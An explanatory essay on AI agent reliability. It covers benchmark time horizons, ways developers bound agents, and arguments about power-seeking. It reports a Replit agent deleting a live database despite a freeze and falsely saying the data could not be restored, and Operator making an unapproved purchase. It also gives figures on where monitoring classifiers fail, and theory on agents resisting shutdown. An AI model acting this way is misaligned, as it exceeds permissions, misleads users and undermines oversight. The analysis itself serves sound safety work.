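These results have several limits. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold for each benchmark, and another might have produced a different pattern. They relied on a language model to judge safety, and they acknowledge that their choice of metrics is subjective. They set the temperature to zero, which may have made agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The τ-bench results cover 26 airline tasks, so each task accounts for almost 4% of the accuracy score and small differences between models mean little. The newest models they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest.

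Results on METR's software tasks suggest that agents can be more consistent than this. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even if GPT-5 had succeeded only half the time on every task in the last group, its outcome consistency would have been about 0.67. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so runs may diverge less than they do when an agent searches the open web.

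### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgment

METR estimates that the length of tasks agents can complete is growing very quickly. In November 2026, it updated those estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its previous tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours, so the new set includes much longer tasks, along with more open-ended ones.

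*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. This time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase it tenfold in a year. Most of the human times in the new task set are estimates, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon.

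An independent reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this reading. It allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, including tasks that no person had completed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable, because if METR's human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92.

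Progress was much weaker where no program could check the answer. In one of the new tasks, models had to design an evaluation of AI that METR's researchers could use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

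Models have improved somewhat even at designing evaluations. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", where models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". That bar is evidently lower than the quality METR would need to use the work. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

Training is a likely reason for the difference. Reinforcement learning works well for code and mathematics because a program can score thousands of attempts. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and may take months to confirm. Automatic scoring can also affect METR's measurements, because code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to a project's owner. In earlier work, METR found that agents' results dropped substantially when it judged their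 work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models were poor at interpreting what was on the screen. Agents have become much better at using computers since then, so those figures are out of date.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

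Agents' results on work that people need done are a better guide to their usefulness than any benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often agents complete the tasks that the company's researchers give them. In October, agents working without any help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Agents' success rates vary widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, which mostly requires watching for signs of trouble. They failed 75% of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The overall average therefore understates how reliable agents are at monitoring and greatly overstates how reliable they are at writing inference code.

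The doubling since March may understate or overstate the improvement, because researchers choose what to delegate. The success rate rises more slowly than agents' ability if researchers give them harder work as they improve, and faster if researchers learn to avoid the jobs that agents fail at.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system could still fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, because completing some long tasks doesn't mean it can complete most shorter ones without help. OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

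### How far real work lags behind benchmarks

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easily checked ones in METR's original set. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap, using data from OpenAI and Google on how agents perform inside each company. Naam compared the 80% horizon on internal work with three other figures:

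| Source of the longer horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of the matching models | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast from 2025 | 111 | 114 |
| Benchmark scores of the leading models on September 1, 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The last row starts from a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing that by Naam's multiples gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Faisal quotes an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI. Naam concludes that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rely on charts that badly overstate what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

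An 80% horizon of twelve minutes, alongside a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, implies that OpenAI's agents also fail at many short tasks. If the hazard rate were constant, an agent that completed 46% of three-hour tasks would have an 80% horizon of about 52 minutes. Failures on short tasks would be expected if some kinds of work are hard for agents at any length, as the results for training runs and inference code suggest. METR's note on limitations gives another example from SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly follow the hours it takes, and a model's chance of completing it.

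One of three objections Naam answers is that the benchmark horizons may be wrong. They come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and converting that index into a task length adds another source of error. But the horizons would have to be off by a factor of more than thirty to remove the gap, and OpenAI's own comparison shows a gap in the same direction.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. That could explain part of the last row in the table, which uses the leading models from any developer, but it can't easily explain the first row, which compares each company's internal results with the scores of matching models. Anthropic has not published comparable data. METR studied Anthropic's internal work and concluded that Anthropic's models are speeding up AI progress, but Naam objects that Anthropic made METR redact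 the most important evidence.

The third objection, that some of the internal tasks may be impossible, is potentially more serious, because researchers often try things that turn out not to work. If one task in ten were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a constant hazard rate, that would cut its measured horizon by almost half. For impossible tasks alone to produce the 33-fold gap, they would have to make up about 19.5% of the total, just short of the 20% at which no agent with a constant hazard rate could reach 80% overall. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a lot of the gap or very little, and nobody outside the companies knows what share of the tasks are impossible.

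The two kinds of horizon also measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to a project, and describes its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An OpenAI researcher already knows the code and the history of the problem, and might do the same work much faster. If the internal estimates assume a researcher with that knowledge, a 12-minute task at OpenAI could count as an hour or more on METR's scale.

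Naam is probably right that agents do worse on real research than benchmark horizons suggest, but a precise multiple such as 33 or 133 isn't well supported, because the 80% horizon is very sensitive to impossible tasks and to short tasks that agents can't do. The 46% figure is more reliable because it is a success rate over a stated range of task lengths and needs no conversion.

### Which gaps are closing

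Agents have improved most clearly in calibration and in following rules, and Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for both. Most agents already cope well with the tool failures in their tests. Success on long tasks that a program can check is also rising quickly.

Agents' consistency from one run to the next has improved little. They have become better at telling their good work from their bad on customer service tasks, but not on open-ended ones. They are also improving at work that depends on judgment, though from a low starting point, and METR has too few tasks to estimate how fast.

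An agent's unreliability matters less when someone checks its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. They argue that agents with more autonomy should be required to be more reliable. This would explain why programming agents became popular while they were still unreliable, since a programmer usually reviews the code before using it.

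Reliability also depends on what counts as a failure. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that an agent behaves reliably when it recognizes that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person. By that standard, an AI insurance agent that completes 90% of requests and correctly hands over the other 10% has not failed. They also require any claim of reliability to define failure, state the operating conditions and give evidence from the exact system in use, with new tests whenever the model, prompt or tools change. A developer can meet those requirements for an agent that handles one kind of request, but they are much harder to meet for an agent that chooses its own tasks, because nobody can list its operating conditions in advance.

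## How developers bound an agent's task

Developers can make an agent's operating conditions easier to list by limiting what the agent does. They can fix the order of its steps, define when it must stop, cap its steps and spending, give it few tools, allow only reversible actions, isolate it from live systems, and require a person's approval before important actions. Each bound prevents only some failures, so developers usually combine several. Software restrictions can be firmer than instructions in the prompt, because they can make a forbidden action impossible rather than just less likely.

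### A refund agent, built twice

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle emails such as "My headphones arrived broken and I'd like my money back." The shop refunds damaged goods within 30 days of delivery, and a manager must approve any refund over $100. A developer could build the agent as a workflow:

```
kind = ask the model to classify the email
if kind is not "refund": pass the email to another team and stop
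order = look up the order number in the shop's records
if there is no exact match: pass the email to a person and stop
reason = ask the model to choose: damaged, late, unwanted or other
if reason is not "damaged", or delivery was over 30 days ago:
    pass the email to a person and stop
amount = the price in the order record
if amount > $100: wait for a manager to approve, or stop if refused
issue the refund
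ask the model to write a confirmation, and send it
```

The model classifies the email, picks a reason and writes a reply. Ordinary code does everything else. The developer could instead give the model the whole job in a free-running loop:

```
goal  = "Resolve the customer's problem, following the refund policy"
tools = search orders, search customers, edit account, issue refund, send email
repeat:
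    action = ask the model for the next action, given goal, policy and history
    if action is "finished": stop
    result = run the action
    add the action and result to the history
```

| What can go wrong | Workflow | Free-running loop |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads the email | The email goes down the wrong path, and no later step reconsiders it | The model may act on the mistake, or notice it later |
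| The customer gives the wrong order number | The email goes to a person | The model may find the right order, or refund one that merely looks similar |
| The refund breaks the policy | Code checks the date and amount, but relies on the model for the reason | The model may overlook any part of the policy |
| The shop pays twice | Only if the customer writes twice and the code doesn't check for earlier refunds | Also possible within one run, if the model repeats an action |
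| The agent never finishes | Every path has an end | Nothing stops it unless the model declares itself finished |
| The reply is false | The model may state the wrong amount | The model may also confirm a refund that it never issued |

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the free-running version in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*. They gave models 150 customer support tasks at a simulated computer parts retailer, with no limit on tool calls. In December 2025, the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of them. Newer models would probably do better, but the kinds of mistakes are still informative. One customer asked about graphics cards and mentioned that the name on the account "should be set to Sarah Kim". GPT-5 took this as an instruction to change the name. That mistake can't happen in the refund workflow, because none of its steps edits an account.

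GPT-5 made another mistake that a workflow would not have prevented. It had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns", and it missed one from a parent whose son had bought something without permission. The parent wanted a refund and mentioned that the package had arrived, so the ticket was a return. The refund workflow begins with a similar judgment, and an error there sends the customer to the wrong team.

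In a third case, an agent's freedom to change its approach helped. A customer wanted a card made by "Vortex Labs", which the retailer's database spelled as one word. Several models searched for the brand, found nothing and reported that the shop didn't carry it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also found nothing, but then searched by product name. A fixed workflow would have stopped after one search unless its developer had foreseen the missing space.

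Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, published in December 2024, gives refund requests as an example of routing, in which a model classifies a message and code sends it to the right process. It also describes customer support as a natural fit for more open-ended agents, since conversations vary and a company can measure how many problems its agent resolves. A shop could use both designs, with an open-ended agent handling the conversation and ordinary code controlling the refund.

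### What each bound prevents

A fixed workflow prevents an agent from skipping a step, changing the order or inventing new tasks. It also gives the developer natural places to add checks, which can greatly raise the chance of finishing a long task correctly. It doesn't prevent mistakes within a step, and it handles unforeseen cases badly or passes them to a person.

A stopping test prevents an agent from working forever or declaring success too early. For the refund, the test might be that the payment system shows one refund of the right amount, though this would not establish whether the customer was entitled to it. A test that the model applies to its own work is weaker still but can be useful. In Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*, a hosted service, the developer defines the success criteria, and the agent evaluates its work and retries until it meets them. Anthropic reports that this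 raised success by up to 10 points in an internal test of generating structured files. An agent also needs a way to stop without succeeding. In OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, an agent that fails can halt and return control to the user.

Step and cost budgets limit how long a bad run can last. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) recommends such a budget wherever a model keeps revising its work based on another model's criticism, since the critic can keep finding minor faults long after the quality has stopped improving. But an agent can do a lot of damage in one step, and a budget may stop it partway through a task, for example after it has paid a refund but before it has recorded the payment.

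The developer also has to limit the right quantity. If an agent can issue 500 refunds a day, each capped at $100, a faulty one could still pay out $50,000 daily. A $5,000 cap on total daily refunds would limit each day's loss to that amount, however badly the model behaved.

**A small tool set rules out whole kinds of action if each tool is narrow.** A tool that runs any Python program can do almost anything the computer's permissions allow. Restricting a tool's inputs can also prevent mistakes. When Anthropic built a programming agent, the model made mistakes with file locations written relative to the current folder, and these stopped once the tool required full locations. The shop's refund tool could accept only an order number and look up the price itself, so the model could not enter the wrong amount, though it could still enter the wrong order.

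An agent with read-only access can't delete a record or spend money, but it can still mislead a person who acts on its report, or reveal something private. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of the deployed agents retrieve confidential data. Limiting an agent to reversible actions gives it more freedom than read-only access, but someone has to notice a mistake in time to undo it. The shop could delay each payment by a day so that staff can cancel it, though they can't take back the email promising the money.

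A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent can work without affecting live systems. It contains mistakes the agent makes while working, but any mistake in the finished result remains when that result is used outside the sandbox. A sandboxed agent also cannot issue a real refund, because that requires access to the real payment system. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because developers must configure each new ability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

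Human approval can catch mistakes that no program can detect, such as a refund that follows the policy but rewards an obvious fraud. It works only if the reviewer understands the request and pays attention.

### An instruction to change nothing

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs apps. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent did this during a "code and action freeze", despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

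The freeze seems to have existed only as an instruction. According to SaaStr, Replit apps at the time used a single database for both testing and live data, and users had no mode for planning with the agent without risking changes to their code. The agent needed permission to change the database for its ordinary work, so it also had permission to delete live data.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company had backups and a one-click restore, The Stack reports. The deletion was reversible, but a user who believed the agent might never have tried to reverse it. The agent also wrote that it had panicked after seeing empty results. A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause, and Replit's remedy did not depend on the agent's explanation.

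Masad announced that Replit would give each app separate databases for development and production, improve its restore function and add a planning-only mode. In Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and can only read a copy of it. That restriction would have prevented the agent from deleting Lemkin's live data, even if it had ignored every instruction.

Publishing an app still carries some risk. If the agent has added or removed tables or columns in the development database, publishing makes the same changes to the production database. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval. But if the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename, publishing deletes the column's data. The protection also covers only the production database that Replit manages, so an app connected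 to an outside database may not have it.

### Eggs that nobody ordered

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser through screenshots, a cursor and a keyboard. Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler described a week with it in an article republished by the NZ Herald. He asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, logged it in to his grocery accounts, which had his credit cards saved, and walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his phone alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought eggs for $13.19, more than twice the price it had found on another site, and the tip and fees brought the total to about $31.

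OpenAI's agent Operator was supposed to ask the user before buying anything. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI relied mainly on training the model to do this. On 607 test tasks, Operator asked in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have. If it had an independent 92% chance of asking before each purchase, the chance that it would ask before every one of 20 purchases would be 0.92^20, or about 19%.

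Without safeguards, Operator made 13 errors in 100 typical tasks. Five were severe or hard to reverse, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk by about 90%.

Software can enforce a confirmation more firmly. In an example from OpenAI's current developer guide, the model can request a tool that cancels a customer's order, but the run pauses until a person approves or rejects the action. This suits the shop's refund agent, which has a separate tool for issuing refunds. It is harder with a browser agent like Operator, because the surrounding software receives only a click and must determine whether that click buys eggs or opens a recipe. A user could set a firmer limit by removing saved cards or using a card with a low spending limit.

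OpenAI had a stricter safeguard called watch mode, which paused Operator if the user became inactive or left the page. It applied only to certain sensitive sites, such as email services, and evidently didn't stop this purchase.

The shop's $100 limit shows how the different kinds of bound fail:

| How the developer sets the limit | What happens if the model tries to refund $400 |
|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt | The refund goes through |
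| Training the model to ask first | The refund goes through if the model doesn't ask |
| A second model that reviews each action | The refund goes through if the reviewer misses it |
| A refund tool that rejects larger amounts | The refund fails, but the model may issue four refunds of $100 |

A model that obeys a written limit 99% of the time will still break it about 10 times in 1,000. A limit enforced in software holds every time, but only against the exact action the developer blocked.

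Instructions are still necessary for anything code can't test, such as whether an apology sounds sincere. They can also work well, as the prompt to check prices did in Anthropic's office shop. But an instruction alone is poor protection against a serious, irreversible mistake, as Summer Yue found when her email agent lost the instruction she had given it.

### When people approve almost everything

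When approval requests are frequent, people can stop reading them. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

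To test how closely people read permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after they had already seen 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

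The testers had less reason to be careful in a test environment than on their own projects. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the automated check to recognize. Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in fewer interruptions. Even so, the difference between 13.6% and 89% is very large, and fatigue would explain the decline during a session.

Many users had already weakened the approval system. About half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a request for approval. Many of these rules covered languages such as Python, which made them almost as broad as a rule allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

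On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode, an automated check on the agent's actions, the default in Claude Code on most subscription plans. Auto mode allows read-only actions and edits to files inside the project. A second model reviews riskier actions, such as running commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

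This second model can also make mistakes. In the March version, a quick first stage blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, which would have been disruptive. A slower second stage reduced this to 0.4% but let through 17% of dangerous actions, up from 6.6%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change, for instance, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has improved the check since March but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

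Careful review takes time. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refunds a day, 3% of them are wrong, and a person takes two minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes about 33 hours, or more than four eight-hour workdays. If only the 100 refunds above $100 go to a manager, review takes a little over three hours. About 27 of the 900 unchecked refunds will be wrong, but none can cost the shop more than $100.

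Checking those 900 refunds as well would take 30 hours, or $900 at $30 an hour. Reviewers who catch 90% of mistakes would stop about 24, at $37 each, which may well be worthwhile. Reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would stop fewer than four, at about $245 each. That is more than any of these mistakes could cost, so the shop would do better to review fewer refunds and make sure people read them carefully.

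Requiring approval also takes away some of the convenience that makes an agent useful. Fowler considered Operator's constant pauses to ask for information one of its biggest limitations, though he would have wanted it to pause before buying the eggs.

### What deployed agents looked like in 2025

The study by Pan and colleagues is good evidence of how teams combined these bounds. Of the 20 teams they interviewed, 16 used workflows, some with more than 20 subtasks. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents and focused on the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 survey respondents who gave a number of steps, 68% said their agents ran at most 10 steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% said fewer than five.

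Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without constraints. That team kept the agent in a sandbox and ran strict automated checks on its work before using it.

The teams said they chose workflows because workflows made agents easier to control and gave experts a point at which to review the work. Many were also adapting a business process that already had a fixed order. The teams limited the number of steps because problems were complex, the agents' plans were unpredictable and long runs were slow. Pan and colleagues conclude that organizations deliberately gave up some capability to gain control.

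Other bounds were common. One agent that investigated software failures could write bug reports for engineers but could not change the live system. Another had only the permissions of the employee using it. Some teams released agents to their own staff first, because mistakes there mattered less and experts were close by. Customer-facing agents had tighter limits, such as fixed sequences of actions and mandatory approval at critical steps.

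These figures are rough estimates. The 68% comes from 60 responses, so sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 56% to 80%. The sample also wasn't random. Pan and colleagues began with teams in their own professional network, most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas, and some companies had policies that kept them from taking part. The results also rely on what developers reported, not on an audit of their systems.

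**The study can't show that bounds made these agents succeed.** It covers only agents that reached users, so it doesn't show how many failed projects used workflows or free-running loops. The teams' explanations make it plausible that the bounds helped, but testing this would require comparing both kinds of agent on the same work.

Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025 and describe it as evidence of how developers think, not as a lasting estimate of how common each practice is. Programming agents have since moved toward fewer approvals, as the change in Claude Code's default shows. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in an Anthropic study of its users, experienced users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted the agent more often. This may not apply to other work, because programmers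 can usually run tests and restore old versions, while a clinic that sends an insurer the wrong file can do neither.

### How the advice on workflows changed

In December 2024, Anthropic advised developers to find the simplest solution that worked, which was often a single well-prepared call to a model. It recommended workflows for well-defined tasks that needed predictable results, and agents for open-ended problems with unpredictable steps. It also recommended testing agents extensively in a sandbox, because they cost more and their errors could compound.

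By March 2026, Anthropic had partly reversed this order. It told developers to try a single agent first, with the steps written into its prompt, and to build a workflow only if the agent could not do the task reliably. It still advised starting with the simplest option, but now considered an agent simpler than a workflow. Better models are a likely reason, since code to enforce the steps is less necessary when a model usually follows them.

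Later that year, Anthropic's *A harness for every task* described Claude writing a workflow for each job. A developer's fixed workflow has to cover every case, so it tends to be generic, while the model can design one for the task at hand. This may well improve the result, but it is a weaker bound, because if the model misinterprets the task, its workflow will probably contain the same mistake.

Developers can set firm limits on an agent that plans its own work. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes how the developer chooses the agent's tools, its guardrails and the network rules of the sandbox where it runs. OpenAI's developer guide likewise lets the model choose its actions and has the software pause it. In the shop, the agent could choose how to investigate a complaint, while the refund tool would check the order, the date and the amount.

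Both companies sell access to their models, so they have a commercial reason to encourage longer and more independent runs. They also base their advice mostly on experience with customers and internal tests, which outsiders can't easily check. A developer can test the advice on a particular task by running the workflow and the single agent on the same cases and comparing both their success rates and their mistakes.

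That comparison won't stay valid indefinitely. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because a newer one could break a workflow designed around the old model's behavior. Researchers have paid little attention to how long evidence of an agent's safety lasts. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, classified 262 papers on testing agents and related systems, and only 14 dealt mainly with whether test results remain valid as an agent and its surroundings change.

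## The safety argument for limited goals

Most limits that developers put on agents today guard against mistakes, such as paying a refund twice. Some alignment researchers have a further reason to prefer limited goals. They expect that a very capable agent with an open-ended goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, even if it made no mistakes and its goal sounded harmless.

### How a harmless goal could lead to power-seeking

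Suppose a far more capable version of the business agent has the goal of growing its owner's company. The argument has three steps:

1. The goal always leaves room for a little more. However large the company is, it could be larger.
2. Some things help with almost any goal of this kind. More money and computing power would let the agent do more. It can't grow the company after someone switches it off, and if someone gives it a different goal, its later work will serve that goal instead.
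3. An agent that plans well could work this out. It may then pursue resources, continued operation and an unchanged goal, although nobody asked it to.

Researchers call these instrumental goals because they are useful for reaching some other goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where he called them drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used the example of a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so it would try to stop anyone from turning it off. It would also try to copy itself to other machines and take resources. Omohundro doubted that software barriers would hold for long, because a very capable system would treat each barrier as a problem to solve.

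The argument is simplest for an expected utility maximizer, an agent that scores each possible outcome, weights each score by the outcome's probability, and takes the action with the highest total. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to become agents of this kind, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. For example, a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever.

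The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument in a more general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant agent would not necessarily abandon a pointless one. But agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. Bostrom dislikes calling these goals "drives", since an agent can pursue them without an inner urge, as people do when they file tax returns to avoid trouble.

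Bostrom also gives exceptions. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. An agent might change its own goals so that others can trust its promises. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks advanced technology or faces equally powerful competitors. Bostrom is also less sure than Omohundro that agents will remove every inconsistency, because inconsistencies do little harm to an agent that nobody is trying to exploit. The argument is therefore strongest for a superintelligence with no rivals and much weaker for an agent that runs an office shop.

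### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. They model an agent's world as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. They define the power of a state s as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

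POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for the current state, and V*(s) is the most total reward the agent can collect starting there. The discount rate γ sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state leads only to itself, so its power is 1/2. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the better one, the current state's power is 2/3. With nine states to choose from, it is 9/10.

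Survival is also the best choice under most reward functions because it leaves more options open. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose a game can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. There are six ways to assign 10, 5 and 0 points to these endings. Death is worth the most in two of them, and a fruit is worth the most in the other four. With one shutdown state and 99 other endings, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the assignments.

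The 2019 theorems need several conditions:

- The agent can observe the full state of a finite environment.
- Its policy is optimal, so no other way of acting would earn more reward.
- The options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow the other.
- For the most widely applicable result on shutdown, the agent maximizes its average reward over unlimited time, so early rewards don't matter.

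In these theorems, "most" means most rearrangements of the rewards, with each counted equally, but developers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to specify good ones. They conjecture, but did not prove, that optimal agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

Turner and Tadepalli removed the condition that the agent is optimal. Their version requires only that the agent is retargetable, which roughly means that changing its goal can switch it from one kind of outcome to another. DQN, an early learning algorithm, was not retargetable in the game Montezuma's Revenge because it was too weak to leave the first room, whatever reward it was given. Algorithms that explore better probably are retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that retargetability also makes an algorithm useful, since people want systems they can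 direct to many tasks. They also say that the result isn't concerning if the agent's goals match human interests.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that any of this supports predictions of catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help agents reach their goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The theorems mostly support the first claim, but a catastrophe requires the third. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, for example, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare matters too.

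Thorstad also shows how much the theorems depend on what counts as an option. Suppose a developer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Either the developer has found an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what a real agent would do.

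This is a good objection to treating the theorems as forecasts. But it doesn't show that capable agents will be safe, because their safety depends on which goals training gives them. The philosopher Gallow used decision theory to study agents whose desires are chosen at random. Thorstad reports that Gallow also found that agents tend to keep their options open, but argued that disempowering people might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

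### Why a bounded task can still reward extreme behavior

A bounded task seems to stop the argument at its first step, because a finished task leaves nothing more to do. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that even a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if it is dead.

Suppose the robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't. It normally succeeds 99% of the time, and half of its failures happen because someone switches it off. Disabling the switch would raise its chance of success to 99.5%. If nothing else affects the score, a robot that maximizes its expected score will disable the switch.

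A similar problem can continue after the work is done. Bostrom describes an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check that there really are 32 and that each one meets the specification, and then check again. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an error, and each check removes 90% of the remaining risk:

| Checks | Remaining chance of an error | Gain from the latest check |
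|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.9 points |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.09 points |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.009 points |

The gain from each check shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so a maximizer with no better option would keep checking. If the agent lost 0.05 points for each check, it would stop after two.

A bounded task therefore weakens the argument considerably. The agent has little to gain from more resources, whereas with an open-ended goal, the next million dollars might be worth as much as the last. Even a small penalty can outweigh the bounded agent's gain, but the penalty has to cover everything the agent might use or damage. If the robot's score counts only its own electricity, taking over someone else's computer to run more checks won't lower its score.

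### Task-directed AI and satisficing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting an agent's effort as well as its task. The *Task-directed AGI* entry on Arbital, a reference site he helped create, describes a system that follows a series of orders from people. It can complete each order with bounded effort and resources, and it can ask the user questions before and during the work. It may still plan and act by itself within a task.

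The main attraction of limited goals is that they may require only limited abilities. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky recommends not running a dangerous search at all, rather than running it and trying to ensure that it returns a safe answer. For example, an agent that designs a water pump doesn't need to consider how its users might react to different arguments. But Yudkowsky warns that good limits are harder to devise than they look, because becoming more capable helps an agent with so many tasks that developers would have to prevent it in many places.

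Every part of the system needs a limit too. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* gives the example of a subprocess that tries to maximize memory efficiency. The subprocess's goal has no end point, even if the agent's overall task does.

Satisficing is a simple way to limit effort. A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough and doesn't look for the best one. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes an agent that scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A maximizer might turn all the matter it can reach into pink cars, because this very slightly raises the probability that at least one car is pink. A satisficer might accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95, so it could paint one car and stop.

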